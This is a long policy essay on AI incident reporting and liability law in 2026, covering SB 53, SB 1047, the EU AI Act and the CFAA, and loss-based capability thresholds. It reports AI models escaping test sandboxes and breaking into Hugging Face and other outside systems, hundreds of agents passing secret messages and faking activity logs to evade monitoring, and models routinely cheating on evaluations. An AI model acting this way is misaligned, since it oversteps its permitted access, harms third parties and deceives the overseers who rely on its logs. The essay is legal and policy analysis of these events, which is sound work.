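OpenAI's reading is coherent. A model can reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws even if it can't run a long operation alone, and safeguards against a model pursuing its own plans matter less if it can't sustain them. But that is a reason to write the condition into the framework, which SB 53 allows a developer to revise. OpenAI instead explained the condition in a document released with the model, after it knew which reading suited it.

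Because SB 53 makes published frameworks binding on large developers, OpenAI could face a fine if the Midas Project is right. California's Attorney General would not say whether there was an investigation. If a court had to choose between the readings, the usual rules of interpretation would conflict. Judges tend to read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it and an ambiguous penal law in favour of the accused. A safety framework resembles both, because the company writes it and the state can penalise the company for breaking it. Legislators could settle the matter by stating that an unclear promise has its stricter meaning until the developer publishes a revision, but developers might respond by promising less.

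### Could text prediction provide a number?

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that would avoid much of the argument about hacking tests. It applies to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it did not see in training. For every token, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Researchers then calculate:

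loss = the average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A lower loss means better predictions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's private code as about 0.99, which means the model assigned the correct token a probability of 37% on average (a geometric average). OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss had fallen to about 0.76, which corresponds to an average probability of 47%.

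Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Loss has some of the appeal of compute as a trigger for legal duties, because developers can measure it well before release. Unlike compute, it also reflects improvements in training methods. The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 operations to train. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a good candidate for one measure among several, and quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than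 compute alone.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the company's loss figures and explains why loss is a poor basis for a limit. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, but it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses, but both have a loss of about 0.904, so a limit of 0.90 would have allowed both.

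Kaplan also worries that if a rule capped only pretraining, developers could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Other proxies have the same problem, but this loophole might leave people worse off than having no limit. OpenAI's proposal mentions "other measurements", which could include tests of finished models, but those tests would raise the arguments about tools and comparisons again.

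The published numbers aren't comparable either, because each company measures loss on its own code. A loss of 0.8 on tidy, repetitive code may reflect less ability than a loss of 0.9 on unusual code. A regulator could test every developer's model on the same new, secret text, measuring loss per character because models divide text into tokens differently. The Rupture Brief notes that neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, names an outside body to check the results. Kaplan's article, however, discusses outside evaluators who work inside the companies. They could run such a test without taking the model off the company's computers, and repeat it after reinforcement learning.

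## Did incident-reporting laws cover the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models?

In July 2026, two AI models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released, and the company had switched off its usual safety filters for the test. Without being told to, the models left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible.

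*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the break-in under California's SB 53, although an unsupervised break-in at another company sounds like a "critical safety incident." The law, which had been in force for more than six months, gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering such an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois define "critical safety incident" identically, but their laws were not yet in force.

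### Three categories that require harm

California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first concerns a model's weights, the parameter values needed to run a copy of it.

| Critical safety incident | July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them, without permission, resulting in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
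| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, because the harm was far too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt, though OpenAI arguably lost control |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

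There is only a weak argument that the break-in meant a catastrophic risk under SB 53 had partly materialised. The break-in involved two of the acts that the law lists under catastrophic risk, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the definition also depends on the size of the harm, and Hugging Face's losses were far below the law's $1 billion threshold.

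The injury requirement produces odd results. If the models had entered a hospital's network and one patient had broken a wrist as a result, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state. But if they had wiped $900 million worth of data at a bank and hurt nobody, none of the first three categories would have applied. Reports of very large harms are also of limited use because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, the government and the public will usually know about such events anyway. Arnold and Llerena would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when no harm follows.

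### Deception, element by element

The fourth category applies only if the event meets every part of it. One requirement is that the model be a frontier model, and Arnold and Llerena treat both of OpenAI's models as frontier models. If neither had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, OpenAI would not have had to report the event, because the act's reporting section (reproduced by CounselStack) only encourages reports about smaller models.

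The model must also have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means of solving the task. Better evidence came in late August, when METR and the research group Redwood Research published an investigation. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the messages and 700 joined the attack.

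A false log deceives the people who rely on it to monitor a model, so the deception element now looks fairly likely to be met. SB 53 doesn't define "deceptive techniques", and a court might ask whether a model can deceive without intending to, but faked records are very strong evidence of deception. Deceiving Hugging Face would not be enough, because the category covers only deception of the model's own developer.

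The next element excludes evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads SB 53 as expressly excluding the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking on set tasks in a closed environment. As far as they know, it did not design the test to elicit deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, because the exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which here means deception. KQED's reading would also exempt models during tests in which the developer has turned off the safeguards.

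The hardest element to meet is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that it did. Being able to hack independently makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, and the break-in caused limited losses and no injuries, far short of mass casualties.

The opposing argument is that a group of agents that can break into Hugging Face might also break into a power company. Hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack, and some of them falsified the records that would have exposed them. OpenAI evidently took the danger seriously, because it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and kept its largest planned run on hold (*The Next Web's OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). But it could have done this out of caution, without concluding that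 its models could kill more than 50 people.

SB 53 doesn't specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk, and much depends on it. If the baseline is the previous model, almost any substantial improvement could count. If it is what the developer believed before the incident, a break-in counts only if the developer didn't expect it.

Because a duty to report requires every element to be met, it can also be unlikely even when each element is more likely than not. Suppose OpenAI's lawyers had put the chance that a court would find deception at 70%, and the same for the evaluation and risk elements. If the three were independent, the chance that a court would find all of them would be about 34%, and the lawyers could reasonably have advised the company that it probably had no duty to report.

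### What did California's officials conclude?

At a hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make companies report "every cybersecurity incident".

The spokesperson is right about the law in general. If a thief tricked an OpenAI accountant into giving up a password and copied the payroll, the state would learn nothing about the risks of frontier models from a report of the theft. At Hugging Face, however, the models carried out the attack. The spokesperson explained why the legislature wanted a reporting threshold, but not why this event fell below it.

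Snow also answered about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings, when much less public evidence about deception was available than later. "Did not meet" is more definite than the text supports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, is more cautious. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the page announcing her new bill, calls it unclear whether the attack or any other incident of the past year met the threshold. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the break-in. Criminal liability is a separate question from whether OpenAI had to file a report.

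Newsom's office responded to criticism of SB 53 by telling Mission Local that the state had designed the law "to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". However, the act's yearly review covers only the definitions of models and developers, not the list of incidents. Even those definitions can't change without new legislation, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard, but it can't expand California's list of incidents.

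### Would the vetoed bill have covered it?

In July, Senator Wiener told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law. In September, he told Mission Local that the incident "would have been covered by SB 1047", the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, because it gave the state several ways to act.

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* used a different term, an "artificial intelligence safety incident". This meant an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in at least one of four ways:

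- A covered model acts autonomously in a way that no user requested.
- Someone steals, misuses or gains access to the model's weights without permission, or the weights escape or come out by accident.
- Technical or administrative controls fail critically.
- Someone uses the model without permission to cause or materially enable critical harm.

The break-in fits the first and third of these well. Researchers had asked the models to solve hacking tasks, not to attack Hugging Face, and the controls around the test had failed. This definition in SB 1047 didn't require deception or exclude evaluations, so OpenAI could not have relied on two of its possible arguments.

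The argument about risk would still have arisen under SB 1047. The bill defined critical harm to include mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. That is half SB 53's figure for damage, but still far above Hugging Face's losses. SB 1047 could even have been harder to apply, because its word "increases" fits an event that reveals a danger less well than SB 53's "demonstrates" does. Stolen weights increase risk because a criminal now has them, but a break-in that the victim stops within days may only reveal a risk that already existed, and might reduce that risk if the developer repairs its controls.

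SB 1047 handled uncertainty better. A developer would have had 72 hours to report to the Attorney General after learning of an incident, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. This would have made it harder for OpenAI to wait for a full investigation before reporting.

Wiener is probably right that the bill would have made a report more likely, but the definition doesn't guarantee one. Other provisions might have helped prevent the break-in itself, including yearly outside audits from 2026 and a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. One of the bill's main prohibitions was on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it didn't apply to training or reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI would have argued that it was evaluating its models.

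### Was the break-in reportable in Europe?

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office, though Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the act required the disclosure.

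Both positions are understandable given the act's definition. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as covering an incident that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough, and there is no deception test. But nobody died at Hugging Face, and a site that hosts AI models probably isn't critical infrastructure. The third item is more likely to apply, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. Whether it does depends on what the models accessed, and in July it was still unclear whether they had taken any customer or partner data. The fourth item depends on whether copying information harms property, and on how much harm is "serious".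 DLA Piper notes that companies have widely criticised such terms as vague.

The duty is clearer under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, explains that signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks. OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Its models got past both its own controls and another company's, so the event fits the category whether the code covers breaches of the signatory's security or of someone else's.

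The European rules might still not cover a similar incident. Meta, which disclosed a breakout by its own models days after OpenAI did, refused to sign the code in 2025, so its duty to report would depend on the act's vaguer definition. If an incident involved only unreleased models, lawyers could also dispute whether the act's duties apply. The code covers a model's whole life cycle, but only for companies that sign it.

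The uncertainty has affected a second case, a security incident known as RubyGems that came to light after the Hugging Face break-in. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it must be reported.

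Even without an incident report, the AI Office can ask a provider for documents, and it doesn't first have to show that an incident was serious. In October it sent such requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). One request concerned the Hugging Face break-in, and the other concerned an Anthropic model that had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these events, so even this power may lead to a dispute.

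### Needing the facts before the report

California requires an incident report to contain only the date, a short and plain statement of what happened, whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. Those reasons are difficult to give for the fourth category of incident, where a developer has to explain that its model deceived it and that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer has to investigate to find out whether that is true, but the report was supposed to prompt the investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that a law shouldn't require this information before a report is made, because incident reporting exists to produce it.

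If OpenAI discovered the incident by 21 July, when it announced it, the 15-day reporting period ended no later than 5 August. The outside findings about faked logs came about three weeks later. OpenAI may have known about the logs much earlier, but outsiders can't easily check. METR and Redwood examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

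It is also unclear when the 15 days begin. They run from "discovering the critical safety incident", and a developer could argue that it had discovered only a break-in until its investigation established deception and increased risk. If so, a slow investigation would postpone the deadline, and a company that never examined its logs might never have anything to report. A court might well reject this argument, but a developer could rely on it for months before a court ruled.

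Having to give reasons also discourages a cautious company from reporting when it is unsure, because it would be stating in writing that its model had become materially more dangerous. SB 53 helps by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law, but officials can pass them to the legislature and the federal government. In Europe, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Under the code of practice, a provider first reports what it knows and records what it doesn't, then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California allows amended reports, but the first one must explain why the incident qualifies.

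Some reporting threshold is still necessary. METR had found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluation tasks, so a duty to report every attempted deception could overwhelm the Office of Emergency Services. Singer and colleagues list how incident reports are sorted among the choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

Road traffic law deals with this by tying the duty to report to an event people can recognise at once. After a collision that damages another car, a British driver must stop and give their details, or report it to the police within 24 hours. The driver doesn't have to decide first whether anybody drove dangerously. A similar AI rule could require a report whenever a model enters an outsider's computer without permission, and leave the state to judge how dangerous it was. OpenAI would have known this had happened as soon as it traced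 the intrusion to its models, whatever it later learned about their deception.

### How well do the proposed repairs work?

Arnold and Llerena would have developers report the events that most help governments understand risk, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological capability, and failures of safety or security. They think the state laws could cover many more events, and save narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures, because the required reports are so short. A developer dealing with an urgent incident could send a simple notice first and a fuller account afterwards.

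This would easily cover the July break-in. But "unexpected" depends on what the developer expected, and a company could say it had foreseen almost anything. Arnold and Llerena would give an agency limited power to refine the categories, which should reduce these disputes, and power to investigate when a report omits something important. The 2025 article *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* observes that existing proposals have different and sometimes conflicting designs and policy goals. A system meant to support penalties needs a more exact trigger than one meant to help officials learn, which can tolerate many unimportant reports.

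On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The Next Web reports that OpenAI defined serious incidents as conduct that could get around an outside organisation's security controls and expose that organisation's confidential information. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and declined to support SB 53 until Newsom signed it.

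This definition is much easier to apply than the deception category, and "could" means that a developer needn't prove that the models took anything. Four cases, the first two real and the last two hypothetical, show where it falls short.

| Incident | SB 53 | SB 1047 | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models enter Hugging Face's systems | Arguable | Likely | Yes |
| A model leaves its test environment and posts on a public website | Probably not | Possible | Probably not |
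| A model wipes $900 million worth of a bank's data, copies nothing and hurts nobody | Only if it also deceived its developer | Yes | Unclear |
| A model enters a hospital's network and one patient is slightly hurt | Yes | Likely | Yes, if it could have exposed confidential records |

In the second case, another unreleased OpenAI model left its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI disclosed this the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. Posting on a site that accepts posts doesn't bypass the site's security, so OpenAI's wording would probably exclude this case, although a regulator would surely want to know that the model had got out.

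The bank is a problem because the wording requires a threat to confidential information. Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack has the opposite fault, because it covers damage to data but probably not copying. A reporting law could avoid both faults by covering any case where a model accesses an outsider's system without authorisation, whether or not it copies, changes or destroys anything.

California had not changed the definition by early December. Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, reports that OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and that lawmakers at a hearing on SB 53 in late October were still promising a package of bills for the next session. On 18 November the Governor of California published recommendations that included expanding incident reporting, and referred to dozens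 of recent cases in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

Bauer-Kahan introduced the resulting bill, AB 1, on 7 December. According to the announcement, it would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include the past summer's losses of control. Developers would have 24 hours to report instead of 15 days, and one hour to alert an authority if lives were at imminent risk. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *RTFB* that the bill would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations. The lower threshold would make it harder for a developer to avoid reporting by arguing that the model involved was too small to be covered.

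The shorter deadline makes the reporting trigger more important. A developer can discover within a day that its model has entered somebody else's computer, but it probably can't determine in that time whether the model deceived it or how much the risk of a catastrophe has risen. If AB 1 kept such tests for the incidents it adds, developers would have less time to apply them.

The bill would also let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, including orders to disclose information relevant to a critical safety incident. This could help the state get facts that a developer hasn't volunteered, though it would help less if officials first had to prove that the event met the definition. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the legislature will begin work on the bill in earnest on 4 January 2027. Until it changes the law, officials would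 judge another break-in like the one at Hugging Face by the same four categories.

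## Who is at fault when a model attacks without being told to?

A developer can report a break-in by its models without saying who was at fault, but a ban on such break-ins has to identify an offender and specify what that offender must have known or intended. The model can't be the offender because it isn't a legal person. Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for human intruders who know they lack permission, but nobody at OpenAI had told its models to enter Hugging Face's systems.

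### What must a prosecutor prove?

*AI Gone Rogue*, a Ballard Spahr legal alert, explains that the CFAA grades its offences by the offender's mental state (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

| Offence | Mental state for the act | Mental state for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intentional access | None |
| Fraud | Knowing access, with intent to defraud | Covered by the intent to defraud |
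| Sending harmful code | Knowing transmission | Intentional damage |
| Reckless damage | Intentional access | Recklessness |
| Damage and loss | Intentional access | None |

*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), a CyberScoop article, reports that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised "at the time of the defendant's conduct". If the conduct was starting the test, OpenAI's researchers presumably did not yet know of any intrusion at Hugging Face. A charge would be much more plausible against an engineer who watched agents enter someone else's server and let them continue.

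Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors could still argue that a company recklessly disregarded a known risk if it switched off a capable model's safeguards, told the model to exploit software flaws and left it a route to the internet. But "recklessly" in the act describes how the offender causes damage, and the access must still be intentional. Civil claims have the same problem, because victims can sue only over a violation of the act.

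The alert cites two cases in support. In 1991 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In 2021 a court in Georgia held that a car owner had adequately alleged intent by Porsche, whose remote software update had accidentally caused damage. Neither case required the defendant to have intended the damage, but both defendants had deliberately sent software to other people's computers. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, had set their models to work in a closed test.

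A prosecutor might try to transfer the intent, as courts do when someone aims at one person and hits another. However, the researchers intended to break into a test network, which is lawful, so they had no criminal intent to transfer.

In June 2026 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. An executive order can't amend a statute, so prosecutors still have to prove the mental states in the table.

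### Three lawyers on the same facts

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on OpenAI's incidents. Ohm said the result would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

Comparing the model to an employee has some legal force. American courts can convict a company of a crime that an employee committed while doing the company's work and at least partly for its benefit, even if the company had forbidden it. But an employee is a person, so if one falsifies logs, a jury can infer what they knew. If an AI agent falsified them, a court would have to treat the false logs as evidence of knowledge and then attribute that knowledge to the company. Cohen and colleagues wrote in August that no court had yet addressed how to measure intent when an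 AI system causes an intrusion. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that Congress settle the matter by imputing liability to a responsible person or company when a model acts without human oversight.

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look to the CFAA as it stands. He also doubted that amending it would help, since such laws are supposed to be "technology neutral". Bailey is probably right about the present text. His point about neutrality is less convincing, because Ohm could reply that a neutral law would treat an agent's break-in like an employee's.

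Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks only the first company whose model attacked without being told to could say it hadn't known the model could do so. By the third or fourth incident, in Kajunju's view, a developer that lets it happen again is acting knowingly.

ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article, reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May and that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health statistics portal on 18 June. The public learned of both only after the Hugging Face break-in, so their earlier dates don't show what OpenAI's managers knew in July. By October, though, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed intrusions by their models, so none of them could plausibly be surprised by another.

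Even that is only general knowledge. Suppose, with invented figures, that one hacking test in 2,000 leads to a break-in on an outside system, and a developer runs 10,000 tests a year. The chance of at least one break-in is over 99%, but the developer can't tell which test will cause it or who the victim will be. Similarly, a haulage company knows that some of its drivers will speed this year without knowing that a particular driver is speeding now. Kajunju's argument therefore supports a finding of recklessness or negligence more strongly than one of intentional access to a particular computer.

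### Five ways to write the rule

Suppose a developer is testing how well an agent can attack a simulated network. In March an engineer reports that the agent has sent messages to computers outside the test. In April an outside evaluator warns that the agent could escape through the only link between the test network and the internet. The head of testing reads both warnings and orders a repair, but lets the tests continue in the meantime. In May the agent, which nobody told to leave the test, escapes through the link and copies files from an accounting firm's server. The firm spends $60,000 investigating.

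| Standard | Sample wording | Did the developer break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | "No person shall intentionally cause an AI agent to access a computer without authorisation." | No |
| Recklessness | "No person shall run an AI agent in conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustified risk that it will access a computer without authorisation." | Probably |
| Negligence | "A developer shall take reasonable care to prevent its agents from accessing computers without authorisation." | Very likely |
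| Strict liability | "A developer shall pay for any loss caused when an agent it runs accesses a computer without authorisation, whatever care it took and whatever instructions it gave." | Yes |
| Duty to prevent | "A developer shall isolate tests of hacking ability from outside networks, and shall stop a test on learning that the isolation may have failed." | Yes, before the break-in |

Under the intent rule, this developer would not be at fault even after twenty warnings. The rule is appropriate when the penalty is a long prison sentence for deliberately using a model to attack others, but it does little about carelessness.

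Under the recklessness rule, the head of testing can hardly deny knowing about the risk. The best defence is that the risk was justified because the tests served safety and a repair was under way. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to reduce safeguards, since a written risk analysis can be an effective defence. In this case, those records would also prove that the head of testing had read both warnings.

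Like SB 53's reporting duty, a recklessness rule can reward companies for not reading their logs. Anthropic reviewed its test records after OpenAI's disclosure and discovered that its models had entered three organisations' systems. Two of the victims hadn't noticed. American criminal courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only with evidence that the company suspected something and avoided finding out. Requiring developers to review the logs would be simpler.

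Negligence doesn't depend on what the developer actually noticed. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that civil lawsuits would most likely rely on it, and that more frequent incidents would make such harm easier to call foreseeable. A formula that an American judge proposed in 1947 shows why. A person is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that pausing the tests until the repair would cost $200,000, and that an escape would cause $5 million in losses on average. If the chance of an escape was 0.1% before the warnings, the expected loss was $5,000 and continuing was reasonable. If the two warnings raised the chance to 10%, the expected loss was $500,000 and the developer should have paused. (Judges rarely have such numbers, but they weigh the same things.)

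Strict liability would make the developer pay in both situations. The accounting firm had no dealings with the developer and no say in the test, so there is a good case for compensating it even if the developer was careful. The rule also gives a company a reason to consider whether a test is worth running at all. But tests of hacking ability are themselves a safety measure, and a developer that has to pay for the accidents they cause may run fewer of them. Running fewer tests would be a mistake for a developer that also had to pay for attacks after release, but a law that covered only tests would encourage it.

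The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model state bill that applies strict liability to "catastrophic harms". Victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. The accounting firm's $60,000 loss is not catastrophic, so the firm would have to rely on existing law, which the bill leaves in place.

A duty to prevent every attack would amount to strict liability, so the sample wording specifies precautions instead. Under that wording, an inspector could have intervened two months before anybody was hurt, because the developer had left a link open and kept testing after the warning in March. But legislators have to choose the precautions in advance. Some tests may need an outside connection, for example to download software, and a rule without an exception would ban them.

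Without the two warnings, the recklessness claim would probably fail and the negligence claim would be much weaker. The developer would still be strictly liable, and leaving the link open would still breach its duty to prevent.

### What has Congress proposed?

The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The sponsors released the text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call the liability provision ambitious. It fits the accounting firm's case well, because the firm is a third party and nobody intended the break-in. The developer's lack of intent, which protects it under the CFAA, would help the firm establish its claim under the Act.

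However, legislators would need to define "unintended". If a criminal tells an agent to attack a hospital, the criminal intends the attack but the developer doesn't. A narrow definition would cover only actions that neither the developer nor the user directed, while a broad one would also make developers liable for their customers' crimes. Legislators would also have to decide whether reasonable care is a defence. If it is, the clause would work much like negligence, and if it isn't, like strict liability.

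Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced in November that the sponsors also want civil penalties and emergency power to stop a model in cases of serious and immediate danger.

Other proposals use different standards. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). If such a bill did not require at least recklessness for its criminal penalties, an engineer could be punished for an intrusion that no one had foreseen. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

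The draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March is closer to a negligence standard. According to Stone, a lawyer at Barnes & Thornburg, it would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. Senators negotiating another proposal have discussed a duty of care that wouldn't depend on a lawsuit. The Commerce Secretary could ask developers for proof of reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that this proposal would override state AI laws.

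The White House also favours liability, but through lawsuits instead of new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt whether US law covers rogue agents. That is a serious problem for the policy, because lawsuits can discipline developers only if victims have a reasonable chance of winning. A victim suing under the CFAA would have to prove that someone intentionally accessed the computer, and probably nobody did.

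### Developer, deployer and user

It makes sense for whoever controls a precaution to have the duty to take it. A deployer here is anyone who runs a model in a product, a business or a test.

| Party | Controls | Suitable duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training and built-in safeguards | Test for attacks nobody requested; warn deployers; fix or withdraw models it hosts |
| Deployer | Passwords, tools, network access and monitoring | Limit what the agent can reach; keep logs; stop it when it leaves its task |
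| User | The task | Not request an attack; stop an agent on learning that it is attacking someone |

One company can have several of these roles. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, defines "deployer" to include a developer that uses its own system, so the developer in the accounting case would have the duties of both a developer and a deployer.

Responsibility is divided further when a developer hires a contractor to test its models. The start-up Irregular was running the tests in which models from Google and Meta hacked other companies, and Meta said a "misconfiguration" at Irregular gave its model internet access. Irregular controlled the network, so it should have had the deployer's duties, but a developer that hires a contractor can reasonably be expected to check the connection. In another incident, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, deliberately turned on internet access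 and turned off the model providers' filters to measure what an agent could do. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that no agent escaped, but that GitHub reportedly confirmed a breach of its terms. It suggests that breach of contract may be the most immediate claim in such cases. Contract claims usually don't require proof of intent, but they help only a victim that has a contract with the person running the agent.

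An ordinary user could also be treated as the intruder when an AI agent breaks into a system without being told to. In Amazon v. Perplexity, a court held that when an AI agent helps a user navigate a website, the user, not the agent, accesses the site under the CFAA. Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the answer may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself communicates with the site. Suppose a customer asks an agent for a cheap flight, and it breaks into an airline's booking system. If the customer is the one who accessed the system, the CFAA identifies them as the intruder even though they knew nothing about the break-in, while the companies that could have prevented it didn't access anything. A rule that gives developers and deployers their own duties avoids this result.

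Victims who win damages also have to collect them. The Institute for Law & AI recommends joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the whole loss from any responsible party. If a court finds the deployer 70% responsible and the developer 30% responsible for a $10 million loss, and the deployer is bankrupt, the developer pays all $10 million. This protects the victim but can be harsh on a developer with a small share of the fault. Developers could try to pass the cost to their customers by contract, which is why the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability.

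#### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor copies, repair them or take them back, so its duties have to apply mainly before publication. It could test the model with the safeguards removed and withhold the weights if the model proves too dangerous. After publication, whoever runs a copy controls the copy's passwords and network access, and should have the deployer's duties.

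It is harder to decide whether a developer should share liability when someone else has modified its model. A second model bill, on product liability, would treat a frontier developer as the manufacturer of its model unless a third party changed it. The Future of Life Institute's summary (2026) says the change must be both substantial and unforeseeable, but the purpose clause in the institute's full text mentions only a substantial alteration. Suppose a criminal removes the safeguards from a downloaded model and the modified agent later attacks a bank. The change may be substantial, but it is easy to foresee, so the developer would remain the manufacturer under the summary and might not under the purpose clause.

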